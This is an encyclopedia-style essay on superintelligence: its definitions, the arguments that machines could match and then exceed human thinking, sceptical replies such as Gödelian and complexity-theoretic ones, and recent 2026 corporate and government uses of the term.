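# Superintelligence as a Hypothetical Technology: The Arguments for Expecting It and the Difficulty of Testing Them

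## What superintelligence means and what is being claimed

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intellect that would far exceed the best human minds in almost every field. No such machine is known to exist. Mathematicians and philosophers have discussed the idea since the early 1950s, and some of the largest AI companies now say they intend to build one. Since nobody can examine a superintelligence, the people who expect it argue from the physical nature of the brain, the past course of computing, trend lines, and expert opinion. Their opponents dispute those arguments, and some also dispute the concept itself.

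### Two definitions

Most definitions of superintelligence descend from one by the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) required slightly less, defining a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* similarly describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

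Good wrote "all" where Bostrom wrote "practically every", so a machine that outperformed everyone at everything except comic verse would meet only Bostrom's definition. Bostrom also did not specify what a superintelligence must be made of. His 1997 examples include networked computers and cultured brain tissue, though nearly all of the later debate concerns digital computers. Both definitions compare the machine with individual people. Neither requires it to outperform a large company or the world's physicists working together, so "smarter than any person" does not by itself mean "able to do anything".

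A human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), could do roughly every intellectual task that a capable human can. This is a lower standard than superintelligence, and Good already distinguished the two. In 1962 B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good conceded that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost, though he gave no calculation for that figure.

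A machine that beats people at only one task does not meet either definition of superintelligence, because both require breadth. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and chess programs have since surpassed every human player, but Deep Blue had no skill outside chess.

### Bostrom's three forms

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises the three kinds of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence would do what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence would consist of many smaller intellects, and its builders could improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do work that no other animal can. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism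 Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, adds that such an intellect must also be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

The reading-group guide illustrates how these forms differ with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. It is not obvious what multiplying quality by ten would mean. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others, so all of them could in the end do the same things, even if they start out good at different ones.

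Not everyone accepts that the first two forms count as superintelligence. In a lecture, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks questioned whether speed alone makes a program more intelligent (Wilks, 2019). He argued that enough parallel processors can always supply speed, whereas recognising patterns depends on indexing and retrieving memories efficiently. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had raised a similar doubt in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Bostrom's definition partly escapes this objection because it concerns performance. A mind that did a century of good physics in a week would outperform every physicist. But this reply works only if the mind is already good at physics before it is sped up.

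The number of minds in a collective superintelligence is a similarly poor guide to how much science it would produce. One reader of the guide claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Another, who had worked on graphene, answered that early researchers had done the easy experiments first. The first reader's claim appears without its data, so it deserves little weight as a measurement. Still, on either explanation, a thousand times as many minds would produce much less than a thousand times as much science.

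### Four claims

Someone who says that superintelligence is coming may be asserting any of four things, and the debate often runs them together.

1. The possibility claim: some physical machine could be superintelligent.
2. The reachability claim: human technology can build one.
3. The date claim: somebody will build one by a stated time.
4. The speed claim: the step from human-level AI to superintelligence will be short.

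A neuroscientist who takes the brain to be a physical mechanism, and sees no reason why it should be the best one that physics allows, accepts the possibility claim. She may still think that the design of anything better is too intricate for people ever to find, or too expensive for any society to pay for, and so reject the reachability claim. These views are consistent, just as a bridge across the Atlantic could be physically possible but too expensive to build.

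Good's forecast shows that disproving the date claim does not disprove the reachability claim. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that logs such predictions, lists this forecast as closed and incorrect. A reader in 2001 had to give up Good's date but could still consistently believe that people would build the machine eventually.

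The date claim does not depend on the speed claim. An engineer might expect human-level AI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2070, after thirty-five years of ordinary, expensive research. Another forecaster might agree on 2035 for human-level AI but expect superintelligence in 2036. The speed claim is also conditional, so a person with no idea when human-level AI will come, or whether it will, can hold that superintelligence would follow within months. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) treated the two claims separately. It outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, and also asked how quickly superintelligence would follow once human-level AI existed.

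The first three claims nest. Whatever people build by 2040 is something that they can build, and whatever they can build is possible. A person's credences, meaning the probabilities that he or she assigns to the claims, must therefore satisfy

P(date) ≤ P(reachability) ≤ P(possibility).

An argument that superintelligence is possible, however good, thus raises the maximum probability that the date claim can have without setting a minimum. Somebody could be certain that a superintelligent machine is possible and still give it a 2 per cent chance of arriving by 2040.

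### From Turing to the laboratories

In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, predicted that machine thinking would soon outstrip human powers once it had started. He also said people should expect machines to take control at some stage. This was an early version of the speed claim, though Turing gave no date.

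Good argued in the 1960s that because designing machines is intellectual work, a sufficiently clever machine could design a cleverer one. Good (1962) held that there should sooner or later be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. His 1965 paper also includes an engineering guess that reads well today. He believed the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be based on a vast artificial neural network and would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does.

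Vinge brought the idea to a wider public with his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity". He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Bostrom's 2014 book shifted attention from the date to the consequences. He argued that the default outcome of building a superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic, and that the design and control of such systems therefore need great care well in advance.

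Within a decade of the book, companies were writing about superintelligence as a practical matter. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders published recommendations for governing superintelligence, which they thought might arrive within ten years. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only goal is to build the technology safely. In June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's AI research and product teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that the division would also include a new laboratory for the next generation of Meta's models.

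### Models, agents and benchmarks

A present-day AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a language model, developers have it repeatedly predict the next word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would have given the actual next fragment a higher probability. Later, people or automatic checkers score the model's answers to questions and tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

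Developers do not program the resulting abilities by hand. Müller (2020) notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that, in machine learning generally, the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data the system has used. Developers therefore find out what a model can do largely by trying it.

A model on its own takes in text or images and returns an output. An AI agent is a model that engineers have connected to tools and placed in a loop. For example, when an agent is asked to repair a faulty program, the model issues a command to run the program. Ordinary software executes the command and returns the error message. The model takes the message as new input and issues another command, and the loop continues until the work is done or the agent reaches a preset limit.

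A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. One widely used example is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest whose answers are whole numbers, so marking them takes no judgement. The usual worry about benchmarks is that a system may have seen the answers beforehand. Good anticipated this problem in chess. He wrote that a machine that beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap would have won "a hollow victory", and he proposed shuffling the pieces at the start into any of 1,440 positions so that memorised openings would be useless. Even if memorisation is ruled out, a perfect score on a mathematics benchmark is evidence only of mathematical ability, while the definition of superintelligence covers virtually everything.

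### How companies and governments use the word

Outside the technical debate, the word's meaning has become much looser. In a 2025 memo to Meta's staff, Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone", which sounds like a consumer product. Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity* defined the term as systems that perform tasks as well as or better than humans, a definition that includes human-level AI.

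On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order telling US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The official reason, quoted in Goel's *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'* (2026), is that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. According to *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a note on the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term for now means exactly what "artificial intelligence" means in existing federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so it includes programs that recommend films.

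On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Despite its name, the accord concerns frontier models, the most capable systems that companies already train and sell. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reported that Trump said in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory.

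Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on November 22, 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving". As the news site Common Dreams noted, he meant a self-improving AI far beyond the best human minds in virtually all domains, not just AI in general, which the government now also calls superintelligence. His main evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had found the proof with the help of Anthropic's model Claude and announced it two days before Wang's statement. Common Dreams called the proof unverified, but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cited a report in *Scientific American* that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid.

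If the proof is valid, it would be an astonishing result, but a human expert and a machine obtained it together in one field, and the strict definition requires superiority in nearly every field. Wang himself said that specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation were still missing, and a machine that lacks those does not yet outperform the best humans in nearly every field. His statement is best read as a claim about timing that gives no date, which makes it hard to test. Elon Musk went further on the same day. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes him as calling the arrival "unequivocal", but one proof could not establish that under Good's and Bostrom's definitions.

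### Advocates and sceptics

Here, "advocates" are people who argue that superintelligence should be expected, whether they welcome it or dread it. Musk is among the hopeful ones. Financial Express' *Trump renames AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* reports his prediction of an "age of abundance", with better medical care for everyone than the rich can buy now. Such hopes rest on the idea, stated in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If AI eased that limit, cures and inventions should come faster. Others draw a darker conclusion from the same premise. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

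The same person often has both hopes and fears about superintelligence. Good began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, but a few pages later he conceded that it might make the human race redundant. Another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good valued the machine at a million times as much as Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative. Wang warns of losing control over the kind of system that his own laboratory is trying to build. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian objected that Wang never says Meta will slow down.

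Sceptics doubt that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, that it will arrive quickly, or that it is defined well enough to predict, but few doubt all of these at once. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denies that it is coming and sees the danger in the people who control existing technology. Wilks questions the concept, doubting that a program is more intelligent just because it is faster. The neuroscientist who accepts the possibility claim but rejects the reachability claim is also a sceptic, though she would agree with an advocate who argued only that physics allows better thinking machines than the human brain.

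## Could a machine match human thinking

The usual argument that a machine could match human thinking starts from the human brain. The brain is a physical object, so physics allows at least one kind of object to think at the human level. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science*, calls people "living proof that some level of intelligence is possible". Engineers can often copy what a physical object does or get the same result by other means, as they did with aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings. So a machine should be able to think at the human level too.

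This argument's first claim, that the brain produces thought, is much better supported than its second, that a machine could do the same. Strokes, drugs and electrodes change how people think in fairly regular ways, as one would expect if the brain produces thought. But a natural example does not guarantee that people can build an artificial one. The Sun releases energy steadily through nuclear fusion, yet engineers who have worked on fusion power since the 1950s have still not sold any electricity from it. The brain is also evidence only that human-level thinking is possible, so expecting machines to exceed that level requires a separate argument.

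### Copying a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one is false. His version from brain emulation runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

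Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, as the parts of a heart do. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries, and "defeaters" to mean disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

Someone who rejects the first premise has to hold that something other than physical mechanism controls the brain. A Cartesian dualist, for instance, thinks that a nonphysical mind acts on the neurons and so changes what people say and do. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this strong form. He does not consider the matter entirely settled, however. A milder dualist, who thinks that consciousness is nonphysical but that neurons alone produce behaviour, can accept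 the premise.

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block attacked the third premise, arguing that an emulation might behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. This is fair, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also concerns performance. But it limits the conclusion, since a machine could meet the standard by doing excellent physics whether or not it had any experience of doing so.

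Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise. Chalmers supports it by saying that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and that neuroscience keeps advancing. The first reason concerns what is possible in principle. No foreseeable computer could track every atom in a brain, so a practical emulation must leave out almost all of that detail. It will work only if some coarser description, perhaps of neurons and their connections, preserves the brain's behaviour. Anyone who doubts the reachability claim will doubt this premise for the same reasons.

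In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and gave his estimates in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers. The estimates he gave most weight start from the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. Roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second, and allowing 1 to 100 operations for each gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also scaled up from artificial systems that do roughly what the retina or the visual cortex does, and he used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, since erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy.

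Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at under 10 per cent. These are one careful person's estimates, the science is unsettled, and the range he found plausible spans a factor of ten thousand.

Computers had already reached that range when he wrote. A V100 chip from Nvidia, costing about $10,000, could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Japan's billion-dollar Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10¹⁷. Nvidia rates the H100, a chip it released in 2022, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, so a single chip now reaches Carlsmith's middle figure. Large AI companies have installed a hundred thousand H100s at single sites, which together could perform about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Unless his estimates are far too low, a lack of raw computing speed is no longer a good reason to reject the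 reachability claim.

A brain-like computer needs memory and software as well as arithmetic. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith repeatedly warns that the right software may be very hard to create. Producing a program by training also takes far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, a neural network that classifies images, uses about 10¹⁰ operations on each image, but training it took about 10¹⁹. A computer that could run a human-level program might therefore be far too weak to train one.

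Nobody has emulated a human brain, and researchers are still far from doing so. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers have used it to simulate some of the circuits for feeding and grooming with highly simplified neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also omits much that an emulation would need, such as how the connections change with experience. Today's language models did not come from attempts to emulate the brain, but Chalmers also listed machine learning and artificial evolution as possible routes to human-level AI. His emulation argument is best read as showing that at least one route exists in principle.

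### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers's second argument, which does not require anyone to copy a brain, starts from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Because somebody might credit evolution's success to a miracle or extraordinary luck, Chalmers suggested rewording the premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that such a person would have to deny the premise openly.

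Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explained in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* why extraordinary luck is harder to rule out than a miracle as an explanation for human intelligence. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Either way, everyone who asks how hard it is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, because there is nobody on the other planets to ask. This is an observation selection effect. A reporter who interviewed only lottery winners would likewise find that all of them had won, whatever the odds. So the fact that humans evolved may tell us very little about how hard intelligence is to produce.

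How much the evolution of intelligence on Earth tells us about whether intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as though picked at random from all observers of the relevant kind. If that kind is "evolved intelligent beings", every one of them finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so the finding cannot favour either the hypothesis that evolving intelligence is easy or the hypothesis that it is hard. The self-indication assumption adds that one's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. Somebody who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would then favour easy evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to one, before considering any fossil evidence.

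That second rule would rescue Chalmers's argument, but as Shulman and Bostrom point out, anyone who follows it and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in such a universe. It seems unwise to rest a claim about engineering on such a rule. The alternative is to look for evidence whose presence the selection effect does not guarantee.

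Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar abilities independently, provides some evidence about how likely intelligence was to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines separated from ours more recently, also use tools. Our existence guarantees that every step necessary for human intelligence happened among our own ancestors, however unlikely it was, but this selection effect does not explain why similar abilities evolved in octopuses. Since complex learning evolved several times from that wormlike ancestor, it was probably not extremely unlikely to evolve from there.

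Evidence from animals such as octopuses and crows cannot rule out a lucky step that they and humans all inherited. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, and that step could have been arbitrarily improbable. Some obscure feature of the shared ancestor may also have made later brains possible, just as eyes in many lineages depend on the same ancient proteins. Octopuses and crows also don't show how hard it is to get from their intelligence to the human level, which no other living species has reached. That absence is only weak evidence of difficulty, since the first species with advanced technology may prevent any rival from appearing. A crow's intelligent behavior might also depend on methods that do not extend to human thinking.

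The timing of evolution gives a little evidence about that final stretch. Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years, so intelligence appeared when roughly four-fifths of the habitable period had passed. Suppose that intelligence required n hard steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets that complete all the steps in time, the proportion that finish within a fraction f of the available time is about fⁿ. For seven steps this is 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated. For a hundred steps it is about two in ten billion.

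Earth's history is therefore strong evidence against hundreds of hard steps, though it is quite compatible with a few. The same model makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, and any single step could have been arbitrarily improbable.

Engineers could also try to repeat evolution by simulating a vast population of creatures and selecting the cleverest. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, assuming about 10²⁵ neurons, a deliberately high figure for all the animals alive at one time. They arrived at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, which they thought a century of progress at the historical rate would not supply. A designer could leave out much of evolution that does not contribute to intelligence,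 such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Anyone who relies on the evolutionary argument must therefore expect engineers to find a method that needs much less computation, and evidence for that has to come from engineering.

### Arguments that it cannot be done

Some critics claim to show that no machine, or no machine of the usual kind, could match a human mind. The oldest of these arguments that still has defenders uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system of formal axioms and rules that a machine could apply and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, a sentence that the system cannot prove. In effect the sentence states its own unprovability, so if the system is consistent, the sentence is true. The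 philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that every machine amounts to such a system, and that a human mathematician can see the truth of the sentence the machine cannot prove. He concluded that no machine is equal to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

A mathematician can prove only that if a formal system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a suitable machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows how to establish that for a program as complicated as a mind. The theorem also covers only consistent systems, and human reasoners contradict themselves. The limit may apply to humans as well as machines. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), a paper on what incompleteness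 means for language models, grants that human mathematical reasoning faces the same limit if one models it as a finite formal system.

Chalmers also replies that even if Penrose is right about the brain, he still treats it as a mechanical system, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same quantum processes. Penrose's argument would then count against ordinary computers but not against machines in general, and Bostrom's definition does not require a superintelligence to be an ordinary computer.

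In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to the idea that thinking consists of following rules. He argued that an experienced driver at a junction sees what matters without looking up what to do, because she has a body, habits and years of practice among other people. A programmer who tried to write this skill down would need rules for when each rule applied, then further rules for those. Dreyfus's claims about chess programs have held up poorly, but this argument does not depend on them.

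Dreyfus's objection was strong against the hand-written programs of his day. It is weaker against neural networks, because their developers let training adjust the weights instead of writing the rules. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system working below the level of symbols, and Chalmers replies that an artificial system could work that way too. Dreyfus's point about the body still stands. If some human understanding comes only from growing up in a physical world, a machine may need a robot body and a long education. That would not make the machine impossible, but it would make it slower and more expensive to build, which bears on the reachability claim.

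Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a more general case in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They hold that the brain and nervous system form a complex dynamic system, whose parts keep changing how they interact with one another and with their surroundings. They argue that nobody can write mathematical models of such systems good enough to reproduce human intelligence on a computer. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad mentions them alongside Lucas and Dreyfus and calls such concerns well taken but controversial. He is sceptical about rapid growth in machine intelligence, but he grants human-level AI for the sake of argument.

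Predicting a complex system and building one that does similar work are different tasks. Meteorologists cannot forecast the weather in a particular town three months ahead, yet their models produce realistic storms. Similarly, a machine could match human thinking without predicting what any particular person will say next. Landgrebe and Smith might answer that an engineer who cannot model a system cannot reproduce its behaviour either. But evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it, and training gives neural networks abilities that their developers could not have specified. So their argument is stronger against brain emulation than against machine intelligence in general.

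The most recent and most precise of these arguments appears in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). It accepts that human cognition may be a form of computation and that a machine could in principle reproduce it. But it claims to prove that learning to do so from data is intractable, meaning that the resources needed become astronomical as situations grow more complex. It therefore disputes that such a machine can be built in practice, at least through machine learning.

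They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and any learning method, present or future. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with something a human might do in it. She must then find a program A, no longer than some limit, that does slightly better than chance at choosing a human-like behaviour:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

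Here B is the set of all behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of s. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

The proof works by contradiction, using a second problem already known to be intractable. A solver is given strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must say which. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the resulting program on fresh strings. That program would beat chance exactly when a perfect one existed, so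 the solver would have an easy way to solve the intractable problem. No such learning method can therefore exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future can only be "decoys" that fail to capture human behaviour even approximately.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Van Rooij and colleagues state the problem in terms of the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows any distribution that a fast program could generate. They prove that no method can quickly learn every such distribution, which does not imply that no method can learn the human one. The same proof would show that a computer cannot feasibly learn to tell bright images from dark ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, which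 neural networks have learned to do.

Human behaviour is much more structured than an arbitrary distribution. People's chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human behaviour mathematically, show that it is hard to learn despite that structure, and account for the fact that some learning systems are built to pick up particular kinds of pattern easily. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-level AI unlearnable, and his objection succeeds against the theorem as it stands. Even a repaired theorem would apply only to learning from samples of behaviour, not to copying a brain's structure.

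### How far the argument reaches

The argument from the brain strongly supports the possibility claim, at least up to the human level. A critic has to identify something the brain does that no artificial system could do. After Chalmers's replies, the only remaining candidate is a nonphysical influence on behaviour, for which there is little evidence. The argument supports the reachability claim less strongly. The computing estimates remove one obstacle, but a working brain does not show that people can find a comparable design or have the resources to search for one. The selection effect also weakens the best reason for thinking that such designs are easy to find.

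The claim about when this will happen has no support. The only time limit in Chalmers's premises is "before long", which he defined as centuries. He endorsed both of his arguments, yet he wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He cited the difficulty of finding the right algorithms and the slow progress of brain emulation. Bengio was similarly confident that people could build machines smarter than themselves, but in the same piece he said there was no scientific basis for predicting how fast AI would advance.

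## Would machines stop at the human level

A machine that only matched people would not be a superintelligence. Advocates see nothing special about the human level, so they expect machines to pass it. Human brains evolved within limits that people who build computers don't face. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, the adult brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and nerve cells are slow. Engineers face other limits, such as the price of chips and electricity, but it would be an odd coincidence if these stopped machines at exactly the human level.

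### What machines could have more of

Bostrom's 2014 book compares neurons with electronics. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of the time ran through about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second or less, while electronic components can signal each other at the speed of light, 300 million metres per second. Signal speed also limits size. For any two parts to exchange a signal and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a brain can be only about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet.

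A machine would not necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person, because a processor does very little in one cycle, whereas billions of neurons work at once. If Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing power is right, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would run a human-level program at roughly human speed, however fast its clock. Running the program a thousand times as fast would take about a thousand such chips, and engineers would have to be able to divide the program among them without leaving most chips waiting for others.

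Speed would still be a great advantage. Bostrom imagines a mind that runs 10,000 times as fast as a human one, reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, four years of work would take three and a half hours. This could work for a thesis in history or mathematics, but a biologist would still have to wait for cell cultures to grow. Speed also wouldn't help a mind that could never have written the thesis at all, as Vinge suggested with his example of a dog's mind run at high speed.

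Copying may matter more than speed. Each surgeon takes about thirty years to raise and train, but once a developer has trained a model, anyone with the file and enough chips can run another copy within hours. Copies can also share what they learn in a way that people cannot. During training, developers routinely run many copies of a network on different data and average the changes to their weights, so every copy gains from all the data. Hinton has stressed this advantage over people, who have to pass on their knowledge slowly, in sentences. But identical copies have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them are less useful than a thousand different experts.

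Bengio adds that machines will have more data and memory than people, and that their builders could leave out human failings such as the need for status or the habit of accepting whatever one's group believes. The point about memory is well supported, but it is doubtful that today's language models lack these failings, since they learn from human writing and pick up many human biases from it.

### Extending the method

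The hardware argument assumes that engineers will know how to use the extra speed and size. Chalmers made that assumption explicit in his 2010 paper. He called a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems, and argued:

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces it, people will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
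3. Extending the method will yield an AI more intelligent than any human.
4. So, absent defeaters, human-level AI will soon lead to AI above the human level.

Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, since parents who repeat the process get another person of much the same kind. Machine learning seems extendible, because developers can enlarge the network, give it more data or train it for longer. Brain emulation is harder to classify, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Engineers could run the copy faster, but they would need some further idea to make it think better.

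Methods can also stop improving. Propeller aircraft flew faster almost every year for four decades, until their blade tips approached the speed of sound and designers who wanted more speed had to turn to jets. An advocate can reply that nothing about intelligence puts such a barrier at the human level. A sceptic can answer that language models may face one because developers train them first to predict what people wrote, and a perfect imitator of people would write no better than people do.

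A model trained to imitate people can outperform them. *Transcendence* (2024), a paper by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, describes a chess model that learned only from games between players rated up to 1,000 and then played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the move that most of them favour is often better than the one that any single player would choose. Combining their choices in this way can correct scattered errors, but it cannot supply an idea that none of the players had. For new ideas, developers rely on a later stage of training, in which automatic checks score the model's answers. These checks need not depend on how a human would have found the answer, so they do not limit the model to human ability.

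### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some sceptics think that the phrase "above the human level" has no clear meaning. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own range, rather than a single dimension. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, but people don't consider squirrels smarter than humans. Kelly also expects a mind built to excel at one kind of thinking to be worse at others.

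The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related complaint in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a magic substance that would let anyone with enough of it solve any problem. To Pinker, an intelligent system is a device with knowledge of how to reach particular goals in particular domains, and it has to acquire that knowledge one domain at a time.

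Advocates can grant that intelligence has no single scale, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a machine to far outperform the best human in nearly every domain. They don't have to combine the domains into one score or decide whether a squirrel is more intelligent than a crow. Similarly, a decathlete who ran faster, jumped higher and threw further than every rival would win under any scoring system.

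This answers the objection about meaninglessness but not the one about trade-offs, which is a claim about what engineers will find. The trade-off objection may hold for a single network of fixed size, but it is less convincing for a whole system. A company can install a thousand specialised programs in one data centre and have another program choose among them, whereas a person has to fit every skill into one brain.

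In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that a brain is only one part of what makes a person intelligent. Intelligence also depends on a human body, a human environment, and the language, books, tools and institutions that earlier people left behind. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not do well, and a child who grows up without human company does not reinvent civilisation. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve only slightly more.

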